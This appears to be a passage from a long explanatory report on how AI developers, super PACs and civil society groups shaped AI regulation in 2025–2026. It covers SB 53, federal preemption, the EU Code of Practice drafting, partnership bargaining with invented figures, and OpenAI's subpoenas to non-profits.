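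Anthropic responds that effective regulation means more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. It also insists its concern about safety is genuine, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026).

SB 53 mostly doesn't support the charge that Anthropic backs rules that hurt small competitors, because a startup with $20 million in revenue does not have to publish the safety framework that Anthropic does. The charge is more plausible for large competitors. Anthropic said SB 53 would formalise what it already did, so the law required little change from it, while a rival with weaker safety practices would have to catch up. Limits on chip exports would also hold back Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic. The company gives a national security reason for those limits and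 may well be right, but it would benefit from them either way.

Anthropic's more recent proposals fit the charge less well. A power to block dangerous models would be most likely to affect the developers with the most capable models, including Anthropic. A cynic could still answer that an established company would cope with the approval process better than a new one.

OpenAI has faced the same accusation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's additions to SB 53 could create a "moat" by making newer companies spend more on safety staff and monitoring, but that the protections might still be necessary. In 2025, OpenAI had asked Newsom to exempt startups from rules that larger companies could handle more easily.

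Weak rules can also be a form of regulatory capture. If AI investors spend tens of millions of dollars to replace state safety laws with a lighter federal one, and the public is less safe as a result, that is as much capture as a licensing scheme that keeps out competitors. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that Leading the Future had tried to "intimidate" legislators into avoiding AI regulation altogether (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). Leading the Future says it wants a "strong, responsible" national framework. It has a legitimate argument about the cost of complying with many different state laws, but its donors would profit if it won that argument, just as Anthropic might profit from some of the rules it wants.

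Both sides have a commercial interest and a public argument, so their motives are a poor way to choose between them. It is more useful to ask which companies a proposal covers, what it would cost them, and whether people with nothing to gain also support it. SB 53 does fairly well on these questions because civil society groups and unions backed it and its main duties fall on the largest developers.

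### The 2026 elections

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Stricter AI safeguards; no weak federal law that overrides the states | A light federal framework in place of state laws |
| Election spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided shortly after the election |
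| Best-known success | Wiener's election to the House | Bores's defeat in his primary |
| Best-known failure | Bores's defeat | Darline Graham's defeat in South Carolina |

Both networks concentrated on the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. Few people vote in them, and an advertising campaign can make an unknown candidate familiar. According to Sledge's analysis of federal filings, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores.

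Bores ran in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, and lost in June. Bloomberg reported that Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, slightly more in total than Sledge found. The side that spent almost twice as much lost, so the result is weak evidence that Leading the Future's money decided the race. The victory also hurt Leading the Future, because it mobilised AI safety advocates and set off the protests at OpenAI. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said he would not give again.

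Public First did better in other races. It spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, win her primary in March. It also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, both won House seats in November. Two people who wrote major state AI laws will therefore join Congress as it decides whether to override such laws.

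Many of Leading the Future's 41 winners held safe seats and would have won without help, so the count overstates the group's influence. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The group's largest gamble in November was on Graham, a Republican senator. Its Republican arm and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on him, but he lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Two Republican House candidates, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost after the group spent more than $500,000 backing them.

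White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. That count reflects crypto spending more than AI spending, since the crypto super PAC Fairshake alone spent $166 million.

These results don't clearly show what voters thought of AI policy, because the Democrats did very well everywhere, winning at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. A Republican backed by either network was likely to struggle in a close race, and several of Public First's own Republican candidates also lost. Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, still called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their choice, and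 two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. The poll can't show how many would have voted differently if not for AI.

The money did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming Republican governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulation. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's largest beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. A super PAC could still succeed by frightening legislators it never targets, and election results would not show that effect. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thinks members of Congress are now more afraid of voters than of the industry's spending.

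### Federal preemption

The two networks disagree mainly about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want mandatory federal safety rules, but Amodei has called federal preemption "too blunt". OpenAI's "reverse federalism" strategy is to promote state rules that it hopes Congress will eventually adopt.

Every attempt to preempt state AI laws by statute has failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to sue states over their AI laws and denying some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Federal Trade Commission proposed in July to treat some state laws as already overridden where they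 conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC, the privacy group that opposed OpenAI's ballot initiative, has disputed the administration's legal authority at each step.

A presidential administration can discourage state laws without overriding them. In February the White House wrote to a Republican leader in Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill much like SB 53, and the bill failed there. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to reintroduce the bill.

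The leading proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, began as a draft published in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would have set federal rules, including twice-yearly independent checks on large frontier developers, in exchange for a three-year block on state laws (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). More than 200 state legislators objected to the block. The act, which the two representatives introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for transparency about risks, independent audits and incident reporting, all of which SB 53 and the Illinois bill also cover. States could still protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI.

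On 19 November, after the election, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", in which the federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Obernolte has not agreed to the change and that Trahan may proceed without him.

Technology companies have less to gain from a floor. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether a floor would leave companies with the current patchwork of laws. At a debate on 1 December, the association's president, Matt Schruers, said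 the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, replied that Congress could achieve consistency by matching the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Democrats will control both houses from January, which makes broad preemption of state laws unlikely. But they will have only 56 of the 60 Senate votes generally needed to pass a bill, and Trump could veto any bill they pass. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, cited the 60-vote threshold when he urged advocates of regulation to build a broad coalition. Opponents of a strict federal law need far fewer allies to block it than supporters need to pass it. If Congress does nothing, SB 53 and similar state laws will stay in force unless the administration persuades a court to strike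 them down.

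## How do partnerships work in Europe and at international summits?

American AI laws depend on elected legislators, and sometimes on voters directly, so developers and their allies have spent heavily on elections. In the European Union, independent experts appointed by officials wrote the most detailed rules for frontier developers. Developers could not remove or bypass these experts by spending on elections or ballot initiatives, so they needed access to them instead. The experts also wanted developers to sign, because the rules were voluntary and would achieve little without the largest companies.

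These rules are the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies to document their general-purpose models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The Act describes these duties broadly, and the Code sets out one way to meet them. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are good enough.

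### How the drafting worked

The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, first leaned towards drafting the Code in private. It opened the process after public and political pressure, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, including developers, publishers, academics and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts chaired four working groups, and the Partnership on AI contributed to all four.

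Only the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the Code. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* explains that other participants could answer online polls, submit written questions, fill in a questionnaire or apply to speak, but each meeting had only ten speaking slots. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft. They published the second on 19 December 2024 and gave participants until 15 January to send written comments, over Christmas and New Year. A small charity might have had one person to read the whole text, which a large company could divide among its policy staff and lawyers.

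Developers could also attend separate workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* justifies these workshops by calling developers the Code's "main addressees". The AI Act gives some support for treating developers differently. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite them to "participate in the drawing-up" of a code, whereas civil society organisations, academics and others "may support the process".

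### The complaint about privileged access

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that investigate corporate lobbying, published a highly critical account of the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. It found that 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited to the developers' workshops.

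Civil society groups attended large online meetings where they couldn't unmute themselves or use a chat. They submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but did not receive one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. The AI Office held a workshop for civil society only after the third draft. According to Dinah van der Geest of the free expression group Article 19, officials said at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

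Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The Commission's own description of the developers' workshops contradicts his claim of equal opportunity. A better defence would have been that the companies had to carry out the rules and knew most about their models. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all.

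The Commission could also have easily reduced the imbalance by sharing the minutes of the developers' workshops, so that rights groups could at least answer the companies' arguments in writing. It promised to share them with every participant when it published the second draft (the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024)), but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said participants never received them.

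Developers had the opposite complaint, with Google telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the companies that build models. In IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, two lawyers at Wilson Sonsini calculated that developers made up only about 4% of participants and argued for giving them a larger role. That figure is a poor measure of influence, since a few companies that can question the chairs directly may achieve more than hundreds of people voting on questions.

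The lawyers and the campaigners did agree that letting outside contractors handle participants' comments was a risk. The Commission had hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), to support the drafting. The lawyers thought it would be a problem if outside consultants screened the comments and drew conclusions from them. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors did review or summarise written comments.

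All three contractors had ties to developers. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several large technology companies. Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members of CEPS, which charges such members €15,000 to €30,000 a year and gives them "input on CEPS research priorities". A developer could therefore be a paying member of a think tank that was also working for its regulator.

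*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. But Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties could be a political problem without automatically amounting to a conflict of interest. There is no public evidence that a contractor left out or distorted anyone's comments.

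### What each side asked for and got

The sharpest dispute was over which risks developers had to assess. The second draft separated systemic risks, which developers had to address, from "additional risks for consideration", which included many threats to fundamental rights. Large-scale illegal discrimination was still on the compulsory list. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for this risk to be made optional, so they had probably coordinated or copied from a shared text. The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, made it optional.

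Sixteen organisations and individuals responded with a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025). The signatories included the children's rights group 5Rights, Article 19 and the European Writers' Council. They objected that companies could now choose which risks to rights they examined, and that outside evaluators would see only those risks. The chairs had said they wanted to build on safety frameworks many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the chairs cited made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material.

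The groups also had allies in the European Parliament. Legislators who had negotiated the AI Act made a similar objection in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. Their support was valuable because they could say with authority what they had meant the law to cover.

The final Code dropped the two-tier list. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The rights groups got back a duty to investigate risks to rights, but discrimination did not return to the list of risks that every company must assess. Because the legislators had asked for much the same thing at the same time, it is hard to tell how much the groups' letter contributed.

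The industry resisted the copyright rules even more, according to a non-profit representative who followed the talks. Earlier drafts required companies to do "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others, but the third draft required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The final version requires companies to keep their web crawlers away from known piracy sites, but *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) points out that the restrictions largely ignore data gathered in other ways, such as from a platform's own users.

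The final Code kept external evaluations of the riskiest models but removed protections for whistleblowers. Lobbying may not be the only reason. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs responsible for the safety chapter wrote that they had faced "challenging legal constraints". They asked the AI Office to set up its own channel for whistleblowers.

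Drafting was also least open in its final months. Experts in the working groups told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission had become much less transparent around the time of the third draft. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that five members of the European Parliament complained that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted. One of the five, Brando Benifei, nevertheless thought that he and his colleagues had secured important protections for rights and copyright.

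Torchio and Goodger, of a Brussels think tank, judged the Code an "acceptable compromise" and thought the Commission had managed most of the process skilfully. WITNESS, a human rights group, also found in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that some of the changes answered civil society's calls for stronger standards. But CCIA Europe, a trade association, said in its statement *AI Act* (2025) that the Code still imposed a "disproportionate burden".

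### The value of a signature

Meta's top lobbyist said in early 2025 that the company would not sign the code without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. These threats were effective because a code without the main developers would have embarrassed the Commission. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that such a code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources".

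Civil society groups could threaten to leave, but this gave them much less power. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others stayed because they feared the text would become weaker without them, even though their presence helped the Commission describe the process as inclusive.

The Commission may have overestimated how much it needed the companies' signatures. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued that the Commission could give the Code general validity across the EU even if they refused to sign. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, which had signed the joint letter on rights. They were hardly neutral, but the AI Act did give the Commission this power.

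The Commission also promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and the AI Office said it would be more lenient towards them over fines. By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which had objected most loudly, had not signed despite the concessions.

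The signatories have since formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. It gives them regular meetings with their regulator. Benifei had also called for "ongoing dialogue with civil society", but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions no equivalent body for outside groups.

### Complaints and the Digital Omnibus

Critics have continued to complain to the Ombudsman, who can make the Commission explain itself. Filing a complaint takes little effort or money. On 19 February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry after a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code let developers avoid recording some of the energy data the AI Act requires (Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*).

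In September the Ombudsman opened another inquiry, into the Commission's appointment of an AI envoy, after a letter from four non-governmental organisations. Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* names the envoy as Mr Snabe. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory alleged that the envoy owned millions of euros of shares in AI companies. Opening an inquiry does not mean that the Ombudsman has found wrongdoing.

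By then the larger dispute was about the AI Act itself. The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU rules on data and AI, as simplification. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) called the proposals an "unprecedented rollback of rights online". Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll back of digital rights* compared the package with the lobbying positions of large technology companies and their associations, and concluded that the companies had shaped the proposals.

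The AI Act amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Businesses had been asking for delays for at least a year. Many European companies shared US developers' view that the Act went too far, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) noted. Their support made it easier to argue that a delay would help Europe compete.

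Slow work on technical standards, as well as lobbying, could plausibly have caused the delay. The AI Act relies on these standards, which European standards bodies can take up to three years to write, and in 2025 the Commission had considered a pause only if the standards ran into problems. Comparing lobbying papers with a proposal shows that companies got something they wanted, but not whether officials would have proposed it anyway.

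Civil society groups could welcome part of the result. From 2 December 2026, the same amendments ban apps that create fake nude images of people without their consent. The joint letter of March 2025 had criticised the Code's third draft for making this kind of abuse an optional concern.

Developers have also used think tanks in European campaigns. In a leaked memo about earlier digital laws, Google proposed to "reset the political narrative" with the help of academic, think tank and transatlantic allies, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. A Google-funded report by the European Centre for International Political Economy then predicted that the EU would lose two million jobs because of the laws. A former chief competition economist at the Commission quickly disputed the estimate.

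### What happens at the summits

Governments have held international AI summits since 2023. Politicians make promises there that companies can later quote, though a summit can't amend a law. At the Paris summit in February 2025, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The third draft, published a month later, had softer rules on discrimination and copyright. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned in Paris that European regulation could kill the technology, so the US government was making much the same case as the developers' lobbyists.

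The next summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. At one session, speakers including Benifei and the AI governance scholar Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed the Code as a possible standard for other countries (Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance*). A session like this helps academics and politicians spread a policy abroad, but it doesn't give civil society groups a say in the commitments that governments and companies negotiate elsewhere at a summit.

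Outside groups can have more influence on the evidence that governments take to these meetings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review published the same month, lists about 30 civil society reviewers, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and the African Centre for Technology Studies. It also lists 18 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

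Both groups commented on the same report, which is a more equal arrangement than the EU's separate workshops. However, a list of names doesn't show whose comments were accepted. The "civil society" label is also loose, since it covers NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry.

### Starting without a history

OpenAI and Anthropic were new to most of the countries that attend these summits. In Washington they can divide lobbying, coalition work and campaigns among specialists, but abroad they often give several of these jobs to one person.

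OpenAI's *EU Member States Policy & Partnerships Lead, Global Affairs* covers several European countries from Dublin, Paris, Madrid or Brussels. The person hired leads campaigns on specific policies and manages relationships with officials, civil society groups and researchers. OpenAI wanted someone with an "established network and credibility" among all of them. A company without established relationships can gain some quickly by hiring a person who has them, though it may lose them if that person leaves.

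Anthropic's *External Affairs, France* describes a similarly broad job, with a salary of €215,000 to €255,000. The recruit is the French government's daily contact at Anthropic, helps the sales team sell Claude to public bodies, and builds a coalition of "government agencies, nonprofits, safety institutes, and academics" that shares knowledge about AI regulation. Government would be a member of this coalition, whereas it is the audience for most American ones. That could give non-profits unusually direct access to officials, but it could also make it unclear whether a meeting is about policy or a sale.

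Anthropic goes further in developing countries, where it wants someone on its Global Impact team to take government relationships from a first meeting to a signed agreement and its delivery. This person would represent Anthropic before ministers, work with United Nations agencies and development banks, contribute to the company's presence at major summits, and travel 30–40% of the time. Useful expertise includes AI models in local languages and countries' control over their own data, which hardly feature in Anthropic's American policy jobs.

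Suppose a health ministry wants an AI tool that answers nurses' questions in a local language. The developer could supply the model, a development bank could pay for the project, and a local charity could train the nurses. If the project went well, the developer would have a working example to present at the next summit and a partner the ministry already trusted. The charity might also be one of the few organisations in the country with practical experience of AI, so the ministry would probably consult it when drafting an AI law. The developer would then have an informed ally before there was any bill to lobby on.

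## What do civil society groups gain and risk?

The charity in the health ministry example would gain work and influence, but it would come to depend on a company it might later need to criticise. American groups often face a harder choice, because their alternative to working with a developer is to campaign against it. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI used subpoenas and a complaint to a regulator against critics it suspected of serving its competitors.

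### What a partner can gain

The available funding has grown quickly. By December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, had awarded $40.5 million to more than 200 non-profits, an average of about $200,000 each (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025). The grants were unrestricted, so recipients could spend them on rent or salaries instead of a project the funder had chosen. In March 2026 the foundation pledged to give $1 billion over the following year (Beaty, 2026).

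The OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI, so a group it funds works against the foundation's financial interest when it campaigns for a law that would reduce the company's profits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved this structure in October 2025 but attached conditions and acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

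Technical access and early information can be worth more than a grant, because a group that sees a product or draft policy early can object while it is still easy to change. In return, the group usually has to agree to confidentiality. METR has done so many times as an evaluator. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. Staff may not comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. An advocacy group that accepted similar rules might learn of a serious fault in a chatbot and have to wait for someone else to report it.

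Taking part in a meeting is valuable if participants can still change the result. Encode's talks over SB 813 led to an amendment, but members of OpenAI's well-being council could only object to a decision the company had already made.

A developer's support may also help a group pass a law that would otherwise fail, or at least remove a rich opponent. Common Sense Media reached a compromise with OpenAI just after a bill it supported was vetoed, and its chief executive, James Steyer, called the compromise "the strongest youth AI safety measure in the nation's history", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026).

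### What it can lose

Developers want partners that the public trusts, but a group can lose that trust by working with them, even unknowingly. According to Futurism, lawyers working for OpenAI founded the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, and child safety groups endorsed its principles without knowing of the company's role. Supporters of those groups could reasonably have asked why the groups hadn't checked.

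A partner may also stop criticising the company without anyone telling it to. Fairplay, which refused to join the coalition, had no relationship with the company to protect. In its *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), Fairplay's director, Josh Golin, dismissed the company's new proposals as "half-measures" and told it to get out of the way of state legislation. A partner could have published the same statement, but it would have had to consider the effect on its next grant or briefing.

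Groups also risk appearing to have approved more than they have. In METR's early work with developers, the companies gave it some non-public access and computing credits, but it had no formal arrangement for evaluating new models. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an earlier warning that a reliable judgement of GPT-4's dangerous abilities would require tests on the final version. A reader who knew only that independent experts had tested GPT-4 could easily have assumed that the experts had approved it.

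Finally, a civil society group that partners with a developer can lose its allies, as Common Sense Media found when groups that had lobbied alongside it attacked its deal with OpenAI. This risk is harder to judge than the others because it depends on what it and its allies could have won together.

### The bargaining problem

A civil society group should compare a developer's offer with what the group can expect to achieve if it refuses. This is difficult because its decision also changes what its allies can expect to achieve if they refuse offers themselves.

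Suppose, with invented numbers, that a children's group and a privacy group both support a strong chatbot bill. The bill is worth 100 points to each group if it passes and zero if it fails. If they work together, it has a 40% chance of passing, so its expected value to each group is 40 points. A developer then offers the children's group a compromise that keeps most of the child safety rules but drops the limits on data collection. If passed, this weaker bill is worth 60 points to the children's group and 20 to the privacy group. With the developer's support, it has an 80% chance of passing if the privacy group stays neutral and a 60% chance if the privacy group fights it. Once the children's group has left the coalition, the strong bill has no realistic chance of passing.

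| Invented outcome | Children's group | Privacy group |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold out for the strong bill | 40 | 40 |
| Children's group makes a separate deal; privacy group stays neutral | 48 | 16 |
| Children's group makes a separate deal; privacy group fights it | 36 | 12 |
| Both negotiate a joint deal | 44 | 44 |

The children's group gains 8 points from the separate deal, and the privacy group loses 24. The privacy group could threaten to fight the deal, and a fight would leave the children's group worse off than if it had turned the deal down. But the privacy group would also lose 4 points by fighting, so the children's group may not believe the threat. The privacy group might fight anyway if it expects more such deals and wants to deter them.

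These figures leave out lost trust. If the children's group expects to lose 12 points in later campaigns because its allies are angry, the separate deal is worth only 36 points, and the group should hold out. But the developer could also approach a parents' group, which might sign first. The children's group would then be left with a compromise it had no part in writing and an expected 30 points. If the chance of this is above 40%, the children's group does better to sign. A developer can therefore benefit from talking to several groups separately, even if it needs only one of them to sign.

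Both groups would do better to negotiate together. The joint deal in the table restores some limits on data collection, is worth 55 points to each group and has an 80% chance of passing. For the children's group, it is worth less than the separate deal appears to be, but more once the trust lost through the separate deal is counted. The developer has to concede more, but it may prefer this to a 40% chance that the strong bill passes.

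Real groups have to guess these numbers, and past results are only a rough guide. In *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025) count 2,152 initiatives filed in California since 1911. Of these, 19% gathered enough signatures, and voters passed 35% of the 401 that reached the ballot, so about one filed initiative in 15 became law. A group with money for a campaign should expect better odds, because many people file initiatives without any means of collecting signatures. An initiative can also be useful without a vote, because for about a decade California has let proponents withdraw a measure before the election, which they can do in exchange for a bill.

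A law's value also depends on how easily legislators can improve it later. According to Ballotpedia (2025), a simple majority of the legislature could have amended Common Sense Media's original initiative, while OpenAI's would have required a two-thirds majority. If chatbots change quickly, a group might reasonably prefer a weaker law that legislators could strengthen the next year.

A group can also ask for more when the developer has no good alternative to a deal. LAist reported speculation among advocates that OpenAI approached Common Sense Media because it feared a ban in California. If that was true, Common Sense Media could probably have held out for better terms.

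### OpenAI's subpoenas

Groups that oppose a developer can be drawn into its legal disputes. In 2025 OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder who accused its leaders of turning it into a moneymaking business. As part of the case, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to non-profits that had questioned its restructuring. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven had said by 20 October that they had received one. They included Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53; the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee; the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI; and the San Francisco Foundation, a local grant-maker.

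The demands to Encode are public because Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, released them. thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, a blog post very critical of the company, reproduces all nine. Six concerned Musk, his associates, other suspected allies or attempts to buy OpenAI. The other three were much broader. OpenAI wanted the name of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates, and all of Encode's documents about OpenAI's governance. It also wanted all documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at his home in August, while legislators were still debating the bill.

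Calvin believed OpenAI was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Encode refused to hand over any documents and said Musk did not fund it. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the refusal (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). He waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to speak publicly because he didn't want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill.

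Free legal help saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Some of the records OpenAI wanted would have exposed former employees who had spoken to the Midas Project in confidence.

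Kwon replied that subpoenas are a routine part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind it. Kwon said "all documents" was standard language that lawyers on both sides then negotiate down. He added that the law firm's usual delivery company had sent the deputy and had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Ann O'Leary, speaking for OpenAI, said in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* that the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers owned shares in its competitors.

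OpenAI could fairly ask Encode about Musk's money, because Encode had chosen to take a side in the lawsuit, but it also asked for communications about a pending bill. Those had little to do with whether Musk was financing a lawsuit, but OpenAI was trying to change the bill and could have learned from them who its opponents were talking to. Its requests to the other groups were even harder to justify. Johnston said the Midas Project had no part in the case, and the San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Lawyers do negotiate broad requests down, but a one-person charity has to find a lawyer first.

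The evidence for hidden backers also looks thin. According to The Decoder, OpenAI suspected that Musk was connected to another group, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, because its chair lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC. The homeowners were an elderly couple. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how the inquiry was relevant, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the non-profits' legal fees.

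In August 2025 a judge said the court was reconsidering its permission for OpenAI to investigate Musk's attempt to buy the company, after seeing how much information OpenAI was seeking. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that on 29 August a magistrate judge temporarily blocked further inquiries into the bid and Meta's possible role in it. In that order, the judge did not decide whether the subpoenas to non-profits were improper.

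Some of the strongest criticism came from inside OpenAI, where Joshua Achiam, the head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He thought it could have engaged productively over SB 53. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

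There is no public evidence that OpenAI subpoenaed anyone for refusing a partnership, but other groups could conclude that opposing the company is expensive. In the invented example, holding out was worth 40 points to the children's group, and the separate deal was worth 36 after subtracting the loss of trust. The group would take the deal if it expected legal bills and staff time to reduce the value of holding out by more than four points.

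### The withdrawn ballot measures

Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no political campaign experience, filed two ballot initiatives on AI in December 2025. One would have created a state commission to approve plans showing how certain AI companies would fulfil their public benefit commitments. The other would have required large developers to get annual certificates for their plans on job losses, safety and loss of human control, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. The state cleared both for signature gathering in early February 2026, and Oldham withdrew them later that month.

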